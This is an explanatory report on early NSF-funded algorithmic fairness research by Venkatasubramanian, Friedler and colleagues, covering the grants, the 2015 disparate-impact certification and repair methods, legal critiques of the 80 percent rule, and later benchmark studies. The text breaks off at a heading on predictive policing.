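# NSF grants to Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler for early algorithmic fairness research

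## The NSF awards and the problem they addressed

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science that studies how automated decision systems come to treat groups of people unequally, and how to measure or prevent this. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, supported some of the field's early work in the 2010s through grants to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Sorelle Friedler and their collaborators. The two most relevant grants came from its BIGDATA program. The first began in 2013 under a title that does not mention fairness, and the second, which began in 2016, was entirely about fairness.

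Both researchers started out in geometry. Friedler wrote her doctoral thesis on geometric algorithms for moving objects, spent two years as a software engineer at Google, and has worked since 2012 at Haverford College, a small liberal arts college in Pennsylvania (Friedler, 2025). Venkatasubramanian worked at the University of Utah during the two awards and is now a professor at Brown University. His Brown profile mentions an early-career NSF award for work on the geometry of probability. Both later served at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

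### Disparate impact, in law and in data

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job, 100 from men and 100 from women, and uses a classifier for the first screening. A classifier is an algorithm that assigns each case to a category (here "interview" or "do not interview"). The company's programmers train it on records of past hires, so it learns which traits were associated with success in those records. Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic, like race or age, on which the law restricts discrimination. If the programmers added a rule that marked women down, that would be disparate treatment, which is intentional or explicit discrimination on the basis of a protected attribute.

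But suppose nobody does that, and the classifier never receives an applicant's sex. It does receive the length of each applicant's longest employment gap, and the women in this pool happen to have longer gaps. It selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women. This is disparate impact, in which a selection process that is neutral on its face produces substantially different outcomes for different protected groups.

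The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power had used high school diplomas and intelligence test scores to make hiring decisions. Both correlated strongly with race. As Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, summarize the case, the Court held the practice illegal because of its effect, even though the company had not explicitly decided by race. They add that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, since an employer can defend a hiring practice by showing a business necessity for it. (This is the law as it stood when they wrote.)

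How different do the outcomes have to be? The Court has resisted fixing a formula, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, uses a guideline known as the 80 percent rule. It flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. In the example the rates are 30 percent and 50 percent, the ratio is 0.6, and the rule flags the process. Feldman and colleagues turned this into a definition. Write X for the protected attribute, with 0 for the minority group and 1 for the majority, and C for the decision. A data set has disparate impact if

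$$\frac{\Pr(C=\text{YES}\mid X=0)}{\Pr(C=\text{YES}\mid X=1)} \le 0.8$$

The definition and the guideline differ slightly at the boundary. If the classifier had picked 40 women, the ratio would be exactly 0.8, which is acceptable under the guideline but not under the definition. A more serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges in a footnote, is that the definition covers only the data set in hand and ignores statistical significance. Three women in ten against five men in ten gives the same result as 300 in a thousand against 500 in a thousand, although the first difference could easily be due to chance. In exchange, the definition provides a number that can be used to prove theorems.

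Computers make the legal question harder to answer. Anyone could read Duke Power's two criteria, but a classifier may combine many attributes in ways its builders struggle to explain, and its owner may refuse to disclose it. Deleting the column for sex achieves little if the remaining columns contain the same information, as the employment gaps did above. Feldman and colleagues therefore proposed examining the data instead of the algorithm, by testing how well the other attributes predict the protected one.

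### The two awards

BIGDATA was a general program for research on large data sets. NSF ran its first call, *Core Techniques and Technologies for Advancing Big Data Science & Engineering (BIGDATA)* (2012), jointly with the National Institutes of Health. The call offered up to $25 million for 15 to 20 projects on managing, analyzing and extracting information from large data sets. A later NSF call, *Critical Techniques, Technologies and Methodologies for Advancing Foundations and Applications*, had a February 2016 deadline and offered up to $26.5 million for 27 to 35 projects. It included a "Foundations" category for theories and techniques of broad use.

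The dates suggest that these were the calls behind the two awards, and the 2016 award's full title includes the letter F, for Foundations. Most of the funding information below comes from the recipients: Venkatasubramanian's funding page at the University of Utah, Friedler's CV, and Haverford College's announcement of the second award, *Sorelle Friedler Awarded NSF Grant*.

| | 2013 award | 2016 award |
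|---|---|---|
| Title | From Data to Users: Providing Interpretable & Verifiable Explanations in Data Mining | Algorithmic Fairness: A Systemic and Foundational Treatment of Nondiscriminatory Data Mining |
| NSF number | 1251049 (inferred) | 1633724 (Utah), 1633387 (Haverford), 1633400 (apparently Data & Society) |
| Dates | September 2013 to August 2017 | July 2016 to June 2019 in Venkatasubramanian's list; 2016 to 2020 in Friedler's |
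| Institutions | University of Utah | University of Utah, Haverford College, Data & Society Research Institute |
| Investigators | Venkatasubramanian | Venkatasubramanian, danah boyd, Friedler |
| Total amount | $500,000 | $953,432 in Friedler's list; $1,200,000 in Venkatasubramanian's |

The number of the 2013 award is an inference, because Venkatasubramanian gives titles without numbers. The inference is fairly safe, since Feldman and colleagues credit NSF grant 1251049 "under the BIGDATA program", and Venkatasubramanian lists only two BIGDATA awards, the second of which had not begun when their paper came out. Daruki, Thaler and Venkatasubramanian (2015) credit the same grant in *Streaming Verification in Data Analysis*, which shows how a client with very little memory can check a computation done by a cloud server. Venkatasubramanian is the only author the two papers share, and checking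 a server's answers fits a project on "verifiable explanations". Still, neither paper gives the project's title, so an NSF award record would be needed to confirm the number.

If the match is right, NSF funded the disparate-impact paper through a project on making data mining explainable. Friedler does not list the 2013 award among her grants. Her side of the collaboration included undergraduates. Michael Feldman, the paper's first author in an alphabetical list, graduated from Haverford in 2015, and the paper drew on his senior thesis. The team presented it that year at KDD, a large data mining conference. Proposals for the 2016 award were not due until the following February, so that award cannot have funded the paper, though the two awards are easy to confuse because they involve nearly the same people and subject.

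The amount of the 2016 award is harder to settle. Venkatasubramanian lists $1,200,000 and Friedler lists $953,432. His figure is not just his own share, since he notes that his amounts are for whole projects. NSF's stated range for the 2016 call, $200,000 to $500,000 a year for three or four years, allows either total. Friedler's figure is better supported because it is exact to the dollar and matches Haverford College's announcement, although her CV and the announcement probably share a source and should not count as independent evidence. The announcement puts the college's portion at $172,742, which leaves $780,690 for Utah and Data & Society, a New York research institute that boyd founded. Venkatasubramanian's figure might be the sum the team requested, and the June 2019 end date the one it first planned, but this is a guess. Their entries for a Mozilla Foundation teaching grant give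 it some support. He lists $150,000 and an end in 2020, while she lists $312,000 and 2021, so he may have entered grants early and not updated them.

### What the 2016 award promised and what it paid for

The abstract of the 2016 award is available on Grantome, a site that copies public grant records. In it, the investigators said they would build a theory of algorithmic fairness that separated mechanisms, beliefs and assumptions, to make unstated assumptions explicit. They would also study the whole data pipeline, from data preparation through learning to evaluation, to find where bias enters unnoticed. They also planned to study feedback loops, in which a model's decisions shape the data it is later trained on. When people act on a biased model's output, they can change the world in ways that make the next model worse.

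In Haverford College's announcement, Friedler gave an example of the last problem from policing. When more police patrol a neighborhood, they observe more crime there, and an algorithm that learns from their observations may keep sending them back. She wanted to know whether this happens, what could be done about it and how long a fix would take to work. The announcement also mentions the question of whether an outsider can find out if an algorithm is fair without access to its proprietary details, which Grantome's text only touches on under the heading of auditing.

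Besides the research, the investigators promised a course curriculum on the ethical, legal and social implications of algorithmic decisions, and guidelines to help policy makers, lawyers and journalists use their tools.

Some of this can be checked in NSF's public repository of papers from the work it funds, which has ten records under Utah's award number, 1633724. Four are blank, and the other six have abstracts that match papers in Friedler's CV. Two of the six deal with feedback. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) models the patrol problem, and *Decision Making with Limited Feedback* (2018) gives learning algorithms for that problem and for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Two others come closest to the promised work on the pipeline. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2019) tests existing methods against each other,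 and *Fairness in representation* (2019) formalizes stereotyping and traces how it leads to unequal allocations later.

The remaining two papers fit the abstract less closely. *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks* (2019) concerns people at the edges of a network who are less likely to hear about opportunities such as job openings. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and boyd wrote with two others, argues that computer scientists' habits of abstraction can make fairness tools ineffective or even dangerously misguided when used in a social setting. The award was meant to formalize fairness, but it also supported this argument about how far formal methods can be trusted.

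NSF lists the paper on information gaps again under the third number, 1633400, along with an essay on "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. Apart from elimination, the essay's subject is the main reason to assign that number to Data & Society.

Some of the promises are harder to trace this way. *The (im)possibility of fairness*, which Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021, is the obvious candidate for the theory that separates beliefs from mechanisms. None of the legible records corresponds to it, though one of the blanks could. Neither a curriculum nor a set of guidelines appears in the repository, but a repository of papers would be unlikely to include either. The same researchers obtained separate money for teaching through the 2019 Mozilla grant, which was for bringing the social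 consequences of design choices into courses on data structures and algorithms.

### Later fairness funding at NSF

The paper on information gaps began a longer line of work. In 2020 NSF made another award, IIS-1955321, for research on fairness in the flow of information through networks. Friedler gives the total as $995,908 and the dates as 2020 to 2025. She names Aaron Clauset, a network scientist at the University of Colorado, and Blair Sullivan as fellow investigators, and says the team originally included Venkatasubramanian and Scheidegger.

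According to Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler Awarded National Science Foundation Grant*, the project starts from the observation that many people find jobs through someone they know, and that people tend to know others demographically like themselves. News of a job can therefore fail to reach a group even if no one decides to exclude it. The team planned to build mathematical models of how position in a network amplifies inequality, and to develop methods for changing the network's structure so that information spreads more evenly. They also planned laboratory experiments, which Clauset would lead, with real information moving among real people. Haverford's share was $128,670, part of it for student researchers.

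By then NSF also had a program specifically for the subject, Fairness in AI, which it and Amazon had announced in 2019. NSF made 21 grants in the first two rounds, according to Amazon Science. The third round added 13 projects in 2022, and NSF put their support at up to $9.5 million. They ranged from speech recognition that works for more kinds of speakers to risk scores in juvenile justice. Amazon was helping pay for research into the fairness of products like its own, which raised a concern about influence. NSF addressed this in the 2021 call by stating that Amazon would provide part of the money but play no role in selecting proposals. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the publicly listed budgets cover only the agency's portion, so adding them up understates the program's total cost.

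The order of events does not show that the two early grants grew into a national program. Friedler lists no grant from the Amazon program, and the institutions that NSF names for the 2022 projects do not include Haverford, Utah or Brown.

There is little evidence on whether NSF cut short any award to either researcher in 2025 or 2026. Friedler's CV, which she updated in September 2025, lists the network award as running to 2025 and mentions no termination, but people do not always note terminations on a CV. The CV also does not show how NSF's support for fairness research as a whole fared in those years. The only grant it lists that extends into 2026 is a private one of $200,000 from the Ford Foundation, which she holds with Danaé Metaxa, for technical support to civil rights audits of AI.

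## What the proofs and conceptual arguments established

In their 2015 paper on disparate impact, Feldman and colleagues proved mathematical results about two problems, certification and repair. Certification means testing whether a data set could let a classifier produce disparate impact, and repair means changing the data so that it no longer could. Other researchers later objected to how the paper translated the law into a formula, and some of its authors later wrote about what formal results of this kind leave out.

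### Certifying data without seeing the algorithm

The paper describes an employer, Alice, whose hiring algorithm uses facts about applicants other than their sex. Bob must check whether she could face a disparate impact claim, but he can see only the data, not the algorithm. He therefore tries to predict each applicant's sex from the other attributes. If nobody can do this, Alice's algorithm can't either, so it cannot treat the two groups very differently. This holds whether Alice chose the attributes innocently or as stand-ins for sex.

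Bob needs a way to score his predictions, and ordinary accuracy will not do. In a pool that is 90 percent men, guessing "man" every time is right 90 percent of the time. The paper instead uses the balanced error rate (BER), the average of the error rates on the two groups:

$$\mathrm{BER}=\frac{\Pr(\text{guess woman}\mid\text{man})+\Pr(\text{guess man}\mid\text{woman})}{2}$$

Always guessing "man" misclassifies every woman and no men, so its BER is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

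The link to disparate impact comes from noticing that any hiring rule can double as a guess about sex. Guess that everyone the rule selects is a man and everyone it rejects is a woman. Let β be the share of women it selects and π the share of men. The guess is wrong about the selected women and the rejected men, so its BER is (β + 1 − π)/2. If the rule has disparate impact, then β/π is at most 0.8, which means that π is at least 1.25β. Therefore

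$$\mathrm{BER}\le\frac{1+\beta-1.25\beta}{2}=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\beta}{8}$$

So if some rule based on the data has disparate impact, it is possible to predict sex from the data with a BER at or below this threshold. The proof also works in reverse. Given a predictor with an error that low, Alice could hire exactly the people it guesses to be men, and her rule would have disparate impact. (Here β is the share of women that this new rule selects.)

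Some examples show how the threshold behaves:

| Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | BER | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.4625 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.4975 |

With rates of 40 and 50 percent, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the BER is at the threshold. With 30 and 60 percent, the BER is far below the threshold, and Bob should have little trouble noticing. The last row has the same ratio of 0.5, but its BER is only 0.0075 below the threshold, and both are close to the 0.5 that a coin toss would give. This is why the guarantee weakens as β approaches zero. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many women it does not mean to hire. If the audit covers everyone interviewed, β falls and the discrimination becomes harder to detect.

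Bob also does not know β for a rule he has never seen. The paper has him estimate it from the data and use the low end of the range if he is unsure. Suppose past decisions selected 40 percent of women, so the threshold is 0.45, and the best possible predictor has a BER of 0.47. Bob certifies the data. But a stricter rule that selects 10 percent of women and 16 percent of men also has a BER of 0.47, so the test does not exclude it, and its ratio of selection rates is 0.625. The certificate therefore covers only rules that select at least as large a share of women as Bob assumed, whereas the paper's stated aim is to cover any classifier.

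The certificate also requires Bob to be very good at prediction. If he fails to predict sex, the information may be absent, or his method may be too weak to find it. The proof assumes he has the predictor with the lowest possible BER. Finding that predictor is NP-hard (roughly, no known method is fast in every case) even among simple linear ones, so the authors approximate it with a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. Successful prediction is more informative than failure because it is direct evidence that the information is there. The authors add that better learning algorithms make the test more sensitive because they can pick up subtler stand-ins for sex. Failing certification shows only that a data set makes disparate impact possible, and Alice's own algorithm may still be harmless.

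### Repairing the data

If the data fail, Alice can ask for a repaired version. The repair changes the attributes that reveal the protected one, based on where each person ranks within their own group, and leaves the recorded decisions unchanged.

The paper illustrates the method with invented test scores. Women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they have the same rank within their groups. Full repair gives both of them the score at that rank in a common distribution with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, which is 625.

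The method builds the common distribution by taking the median of the groups' scores at each rank, which for two groups is the midpoint. Feldman and colleagues prove that this choice minimizes the total distance scores have to move. Afterwards the two groups have identical distributions, so knowing an applicant's score does not help predict their sex. The order within each group stays the same, so Alice can still choose stronger applicants over weaker ones.

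The proof covers only a single attribute. The method repairs multiple attributes separately, which can leave information about group membership in their combinations. Suppose high test scores tend to go with long experience among men and with short experience among women. Separate repairs would give each column the same distribution for both sexes, but the two columns together would still help predict sex.

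Full repair may also remove information that Alice needs, so the paper offers partial repair, with a setting λ that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). In the "geometric" version, each score moves a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. At λ = 0.5, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5, shrinking the gap from 250 points to 125. This version preserves the order within each group. A "combinatorial" version moves values by rank instead, and can sometimes reverse the order of two people in the same group. The authors conjecture but do not prove that the combinatorial version's fairness improves steadily as λ rises. They also warn against treating every loss of accuracy as a drawback, because accuracy at reproducing discriminatory decisions is not worth keeping. Their experiments examine how much accuracy repair loses in practice.

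### The legal objections

The most detailed criticism of the definition is by Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. They accuse the field of "epistemic trespassing", in which people competent in one field pass judgment in another. Under the federal regulation that sets out the 80 percent rule, failing it generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Under the 2015 definition, failing the rule is itself disparate impact. The definition also extends the rule from employment to all decisions, and compares each group with the majority instead of with the group that has the highest rate.

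The change of comparison group can alter the result. Suppose an employer hires 40 percent of applicants from the majority, 60 percent from one minority and 35 percent from another. The regulation uses 60 percent as the benchmark, so the group at 35 percent has a ratio of 0.58. The paper's definition uses 40 percent, which raises that group's ratio to 0.875, too high to indicate disparate impact.

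Courts give the 80 percent rule less weight than tests of statistical significance. Hiring rates of 45 and 50 percent pass the rule, but in a pool of 10,000 applicants split evenly between two groups, chance would almost never produce that difference. The regulation itself lets agencies treat a gap that passes the rule as adverse impact if it is significant, and excuse one that fails if it rests on small numbers. A court must also choose the right population for comparison, such as whether to compare the firefighters who serve Brooklyn with the people of Brooklyn or with all of New York City. Even then, an employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, which leads to the question of whether a less discriminatory alternative would work. As Watkins and colleagues put it, the ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

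Feldman and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism with their caveats about business necessity and statistical significance, but they did not always keep to them. When presenting their experiments, they call only results with a ratio of at least 0.8 "legal", which is the confusion that Watkins and colleagues criticize.

The confusion matters more once it is built into software. Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness tools and found that all but Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested an 80 percent threshold. One of the six, Aequitas, also applied it to quantities such as false positive rates, for which the regulation provides no basis. The open-source tools were downloaded at least 600,000 times in total, but that does not show how many people relied on the threshold or mistook it for legal advice.

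More recent papers disagree about the rule. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) repeats the complaint that machine learning research overemphasizes it, noting that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb". *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) proposes a different measure, the Objective Fairness Index, because a ratio of selection rates lacks the context needed to reflect business necessity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) keeps the ratio but uses it only to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice. It also argues that when one vendor's algorithm screens applicants for many employers, each position needs its own test. This seems right, since a shortfall of women in one job could otherwise cancel out a shortfall of men in another. *Counterfactual,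 Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still calls the rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact, although the EEOC has moved to rescind its decades-old guidelines on the subject, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Repair has its own legal problem because the method needs each person's protected attribute to find their rank. In the invented example, a woman and a man who both score 550 would get different repaired scores. She is at the mean for women, so hers would be 475, while he is three standard deviations above the mean for men, so his would be 700. Only their sex accounts for the 225-point difference, which looks a lot like disparate treatment.

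The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). A city had declined to use the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact by race, and the Court held that this was itself disparate treatment of the firefighters who would have benefited. Feldman and colleagues describe this as a "circularity that any repair to disparate impact needs to address", but do not resolve it. They mention that a repair could group people by something other than the protected attribute. Texas, for example, admits the top ten percent of each high school class to the University of Texas, and the school a student attends correlates with race. Grouping by school would avoid using race explicitly, but it would remove racial differences only to the extent that they follow school lines. The paper also does not establish that a court would accept this approach.

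### Beliefs about data and reality

Whether the 150-point gap in the invented scores should be removed depends on whether it reflects a real difference in ability or a fault in the test. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian built a mathematical framework around this question in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). This paper is the first version of the article they published in 2021. They credit five NSF grants, including number 1251049 and the Utah and Haverford numbers of the 2016 award, so the work cannot be attributed to either BIGDATA award alone.

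The framework separates three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities that a decision should ideally depend on, the observed space contains what someone has measured, and the decision space contains the outcomes. For instance, a college might want to admit students with grit but can only see their answers to a survey about grit. Under this framework, a process is fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. Non-discrimination is a separate property that concerns groups, and it requires that the path from construct to decision not distort the differences between groups much more than it distorts the differences within them.

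Nobody can observe the construct space, so any guarantee requires an assumption about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that measurements closely match the underlying qualities. If measurement changes the distance between two people by at most δ, and the decision rule changes it by at most δ′, then the whole process changes it by at most δ + δ′, so similar people receive similar decisions. The authors call such a rule an individual fairness mechanism.

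The alternative is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so any large gap in the data comes from biased measurement. The assumption can also be a moral choice. A college may accept that groups arrive with different preparation but decide not to hold the difference against them. Under this assumption, a group fairness mechanism, which gives groups similar decisions overall, guarantees non-discrimination. The proof is that the groups start and end close together, so the process cannot have distorted the gap between them much. The bound is less informative than it sounds, though, because it weakens as the authors reduce the small amount of random noise they add to avoid dividing by zero.

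Choosing the wrong mechanism does harm, whether by preserving a gap caused by bias or by removing a real one. Suppose two groups have true average abilities of 60 and 55 but average 60 and 45 on a biased test. An individual fairness mechanism carries the 15-point gap into the decisions. A group fairness mechanism removes the gap entirely, including the 5 points that were real. Both results are wrong, and no one can determine from the test scores alone which error is larger.

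The "impossibility" in the title is partly a theorem and partly an argument. The theorem shows that strict fairness is impossible when decisions come in separate categories, such as admit and reject, even if the measurements are good, provided that applicants are spread out without large gaps. If the pass mark is 70, for example, applicants with 69.9 and 70.1 are almost identical but receive opposite results. The broader claim, that no mechanism can guarantee fairness when measurement is biased against a group, rests on discussion and examples. It is still convincing, because a rule that uses only the measurements cannot identify similar people whose measurements differ because of that bias. The authors regard the definitions as more important than the theorems.

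They also apply the framework to their own earlier work, and classify both the 80 percent rule and the 2015 repair method as assuming "we're all equal". Repair treats the whole difference between two groups' distributions as something to remove. The legal defense of business necessity can be read as a challenge to that assumption, since an employer who shows that a test measures what the job needs is arguing that at least some of the difference is real.

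### Five traps

According to the 2016 paper, researchers should state their assumptions. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues, including Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, doubt that this is enough. They argue that fairness belongs to whole social systems, such as courts or workplaces, and that computer scientists are wrong to treat it as a property of the software inside. They describe five "traps" that follow from this error. The 2016 award and Luminate, a philanthropic organization, supported the work.

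The framing trap is failing to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A risk score may satisfy some guarantee about race, but a judge decides whether to release the defendant. If judges only sometimes follow the score, or override it more often for one group, the guarantee no longer describes what happens to defendants. The portability trap is reusing a method in a setting it was not designed for, such as applying a fairness tool made for hiring to bail decisions. Programmers are especially prone to this because they are trained to value reusable code.

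In the formalism trap, a formula replaces a concept that is partly about procedure and open to political dispute. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" gives the 2015 paper's use of the 80 percent rule as an example and says that "thinking about disparate impact as the 80% threshold alone is incorrect."

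The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it. Judges who see risk scores every day may come to care more about the danger those scores measure than about rehabilitation, which they don't measure. The last trap, solutionism, is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. Before building a fairer risk score for pretrial detention, a city could ask whether it should simply release people charged with nonviolent offenses. The authors recommend working through the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything.

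Selbst and colleagues say that they are not criticizing individual papers, most of which they consider excellent on their own terms. Their critique doesn't affect the 2015 certification theorem, which relates selection rates to error rates and holds under any view of fairness. But a certificate covers only decisions that a classifier makes from the certified data. If a manager picks from the classifier's shortlist, the manager's choices can still have a disparate impact. Certification is best understood as a screening test, which can show an employer that deleting the column for sex has not removed information about sex from the data.

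Repair is harder to justify. It requires someone to decide that a gap between groups should not count, and that decision depends on the attribute and the job. It then adjusts people's scores according to their group, which raises the *Ricci* problem. The mathematics can be used to make this adjustment, but not to justify it.

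## What the data experiments and simulations found

The 2015 theorems assume a perfect predictor, and those about repair also assume a single attribute. Neither assumption holds for real data, so Feldman and colleagues also ran experiments on three data sets.

| Data set | Records | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci firefighter exam | 118 | Combined score of at least 70 percent | Race (white or non-white) |
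| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age (split at 25) |
| US census income ("Adult") | 48,842 | Income above or below $50,000 | Sex |

The first dataset comes from the promotion exam in the *Ricci* case. The team counted everyone who reached the pass mark as promoted, although the real promotions also depended on rank and vacancies. In the credit data, they split applicants at age 25 because earlier researchers had found the most discrimination at that age.

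They prepared 21 versions of each data set: the original and ten degrees of each of the two kinds of partial repair. They then measured disparate impact with three common classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes).

### Certification and repair in practice

For each version, the team compared their accuracy in predicting the protected attribute to the ratio of selection rates that each classifier produced. If certification works, no version that passes should give a ratio below 0.8. A few passing versions did, all very close to the BER threshold. Feldman and colleagues attributed this to error in estimating the minority group's selection rate, which sets the threshold. The test was also not too strict, since every version that failed had at least one classifier with a ratio near or below 0.8. This is good evidence for ordinary classifiers, but an experiment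 with three classifiers cannot test a guarantee meant to cover all classifiers.

The results for repair were more mixed. The team measured utility as one minus the BER, this time for predicting the outcome instead of the protected attribute, so a coin toss scores 50 percent. With a support vector machine, full repair lowered utility from about 74 to 72 percent on the income data, but from about 72 percent to 50 percent, no better than chance, on the credit data. A lender using the fully repaired credit data would treat young and old applicants alike only because it could no longer tell good risks from bad ones. The team suspects that the recorded outcomes themselves explain the difference between the two datasets.

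Partial repair gives the lender an intermediate option. All three data sets began with ratios below 0.8, and the team could raise each ratio above that level. Some settings pushed the ratio above 1, meaning the classifier favored the minority group, which the team considers unfair to the majority.

"Utility" here means agreement with the recorded outcomes, which may be biased. This is clearest in the Ricci data, where the team treated the original pass mark as correct, so the unrepaired scores are perfect by construction. A repair that lets a candidate who scored 68 pass counts as a mistake, even if he would have made an excellent lieutenant. A drop in utility could mean that the classifier has become worse or that it no longer reproduces the results of a bad exam, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the labels because they have nothing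 better.

The method also needs attributes with a natural order, because it works by ranking people. The team first deleted unordered categories, which in the income data would include occupation and marital status. The 74 percent figure therefore comes from a reduced data set, and the experiment doesn't show how much the deleted columns would have helped predict income or how much they would have revealed about people's sex.

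When the team repaired the income data for race and sex together, utility fell by about as much as it had in the worse of the two separate repairs, which they attribute partly to the size of the data set. Their method was also more accurate than three earlier methods at any given level of fairness, but some of that lead may have come from the classifier settings. Their logistic regression already beat the earlier researchers' version before any repair, perhaps because it weighted the two outcomes equally.

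### Auditing a finished model

The same technique can measure what an existing model relies on. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016), Adler, Falk and colleagues test models that they can run but not inspect or retrain. To measure the influence of race, for example, they alter the other attributes until these no longer reveal race, then run the model on the altered data. If its accuracy falls, it was using information about race, either directly or through a stand-in such as zip code.

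Adler and colleagues tested this on invented data in which attribute B was always twice attribute A. A decision tree trained on the data used only A. An earlier auditing method, which measures direct influence, gave B a score of 1.0, meaning that scrambling B did not affect the tree. When they removed all information about B, including the copy in A, the tree's accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.53, little better than chance. Like repair, the audit alters one attribute at a time, so it also misses information carried only by combinations of attributes.

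The paper credits six NSF grants, including number 1251049 and the Utah and Haverford numbers of the 2016 award, so it counts as work under both BIGDATA awards.

### Comparing fairness methods

By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways to make classifiers fairer, usually testing each on data and measures they chose themselves. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, built a public benchmark to test these methods under the same conditions. They compared the 2015 repair with three methods that change the learning algorithm: one trains separate models for each group, one penalizes unfair predictions, and one limits how closely decisions may track the protected attribute. They used four ordinary classifiers as a baseline.

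The team used the three datasets from 2015 and two from Broward County, Florida. The Broward County datasets recorded whether defendants were rearrested within two years, one for any crime (6,167 people) and the other for a violent crime (4,010). The team ran each method on ten random splits, training on two thirds of the records and testing on the other third.

Fairness measures that compare error rates between groups correlated strongly with each other and with overall accuracy. Measures that compare selection rates, such as the disparate impact ratio, formed a second cluster. The team concluded that a few error rates plus one measure of selection rates would usually be enough, and asked researchers not to invent new measures that behave like old ones. They showed these clusters for only two pairings of method and data set, so the exact pattern may differ elsewhere. The measures can also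 conflict. On the income data, methods that correctly identified more of the high earners did worse on one form of calibration, which measures whether a prediction means the same thing for each group.

The results also changed noticeably from one random split to the next. On the income data, the method that limits how closely decisions track sex seemed to offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much between splits that the team doubted it was the best choice. Reporting a single split could make a method look much better or worse than it usually is.

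How the data was prepared also affected the results. Some methods accept several racial categories and others only two. When the team merged the categories into "white" and "not white", the 2015 repair followed by a support vector machine became consistently more accurate. They suggest that ranking people within a group works better when the group is larger. But merging can hide a disadvantage to one minority behind better results for another, which accuracy doesn't measure. In the version published in 2019, the team cites both splits and preparation as reasons to think that fairness methods "might be more brittle than previously thought".

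No method performed best overall, including the repair method. The repair method's accuracy depended on the classifier used after it, while its fairness was mostly less sensitive to how the team coded the data. On the income data, its λ setting traded accuracy for fairness as intended. Three members of the team had also worked on the 2015 paper, so this modest assessment of their own method is fairly credible.

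### The repair method since 2019

Later comparisons have tended to reuse the same few data sets, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out. FairGround, a collection of data sets introduced in *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), is one attempt to widen the range. Its creators compared seven methods, including the 2015 repair, on 136 combinations of data set and protected attribute. They trained 5,440 models, running each method and a baseline on five splits of each combination.

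Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested eight fairness methods on synthetic records produced under differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's data has much effect. Repair barely reduced the gaps between groups, and in some cases slightly worsened both fairness and accuracy. Reweighing, which leaves the attributes unchanged and gives some training examples more influence, did better throughout. The strongest methods adjusted a classifier's decisions after training.

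Angelozzi and Arcolezi prepared their data in the same way for every method, and they think the data did not meet the repair method's requirements as a result. Their result is reasonable evidence of how repair performs in a standard pipeline with noisy synthetic data, but weaker evidence of how it performs on carefully prepared original records.

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, also report that repair changes little, but their results are not enough to judge the method. They calculated the disparate impact ratio from the recorded outcomes before training any classifier, and found 0.360 on the income data both before and after repair. Repair deliberately leaves those outcomes unchanged, so the ratio could not have changed. Their classifier results cover only reweighing, not repair. Their "consistency" score compares people with similar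 attributes, so it should respond to repair, but it is identical to three decimal places before and after repair on all three data sets, perhaps because they calculated it from the unrepaired attributes.

Programmers can still use the method through AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit that calls it the Disparate Impact Remover. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents version 0.6.1, the toolkit accepts only protected attributes with two values, although the original method allows more than two. The same sheet wrongly describes the method as changing the labels. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark relies on AIF360, so researchers were still using the method in 2026. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) lists it among notable methods that developers use in practice, but the listing doesn't show how many of them apply it to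 real decisions.

### Why predictive policing can go wrong

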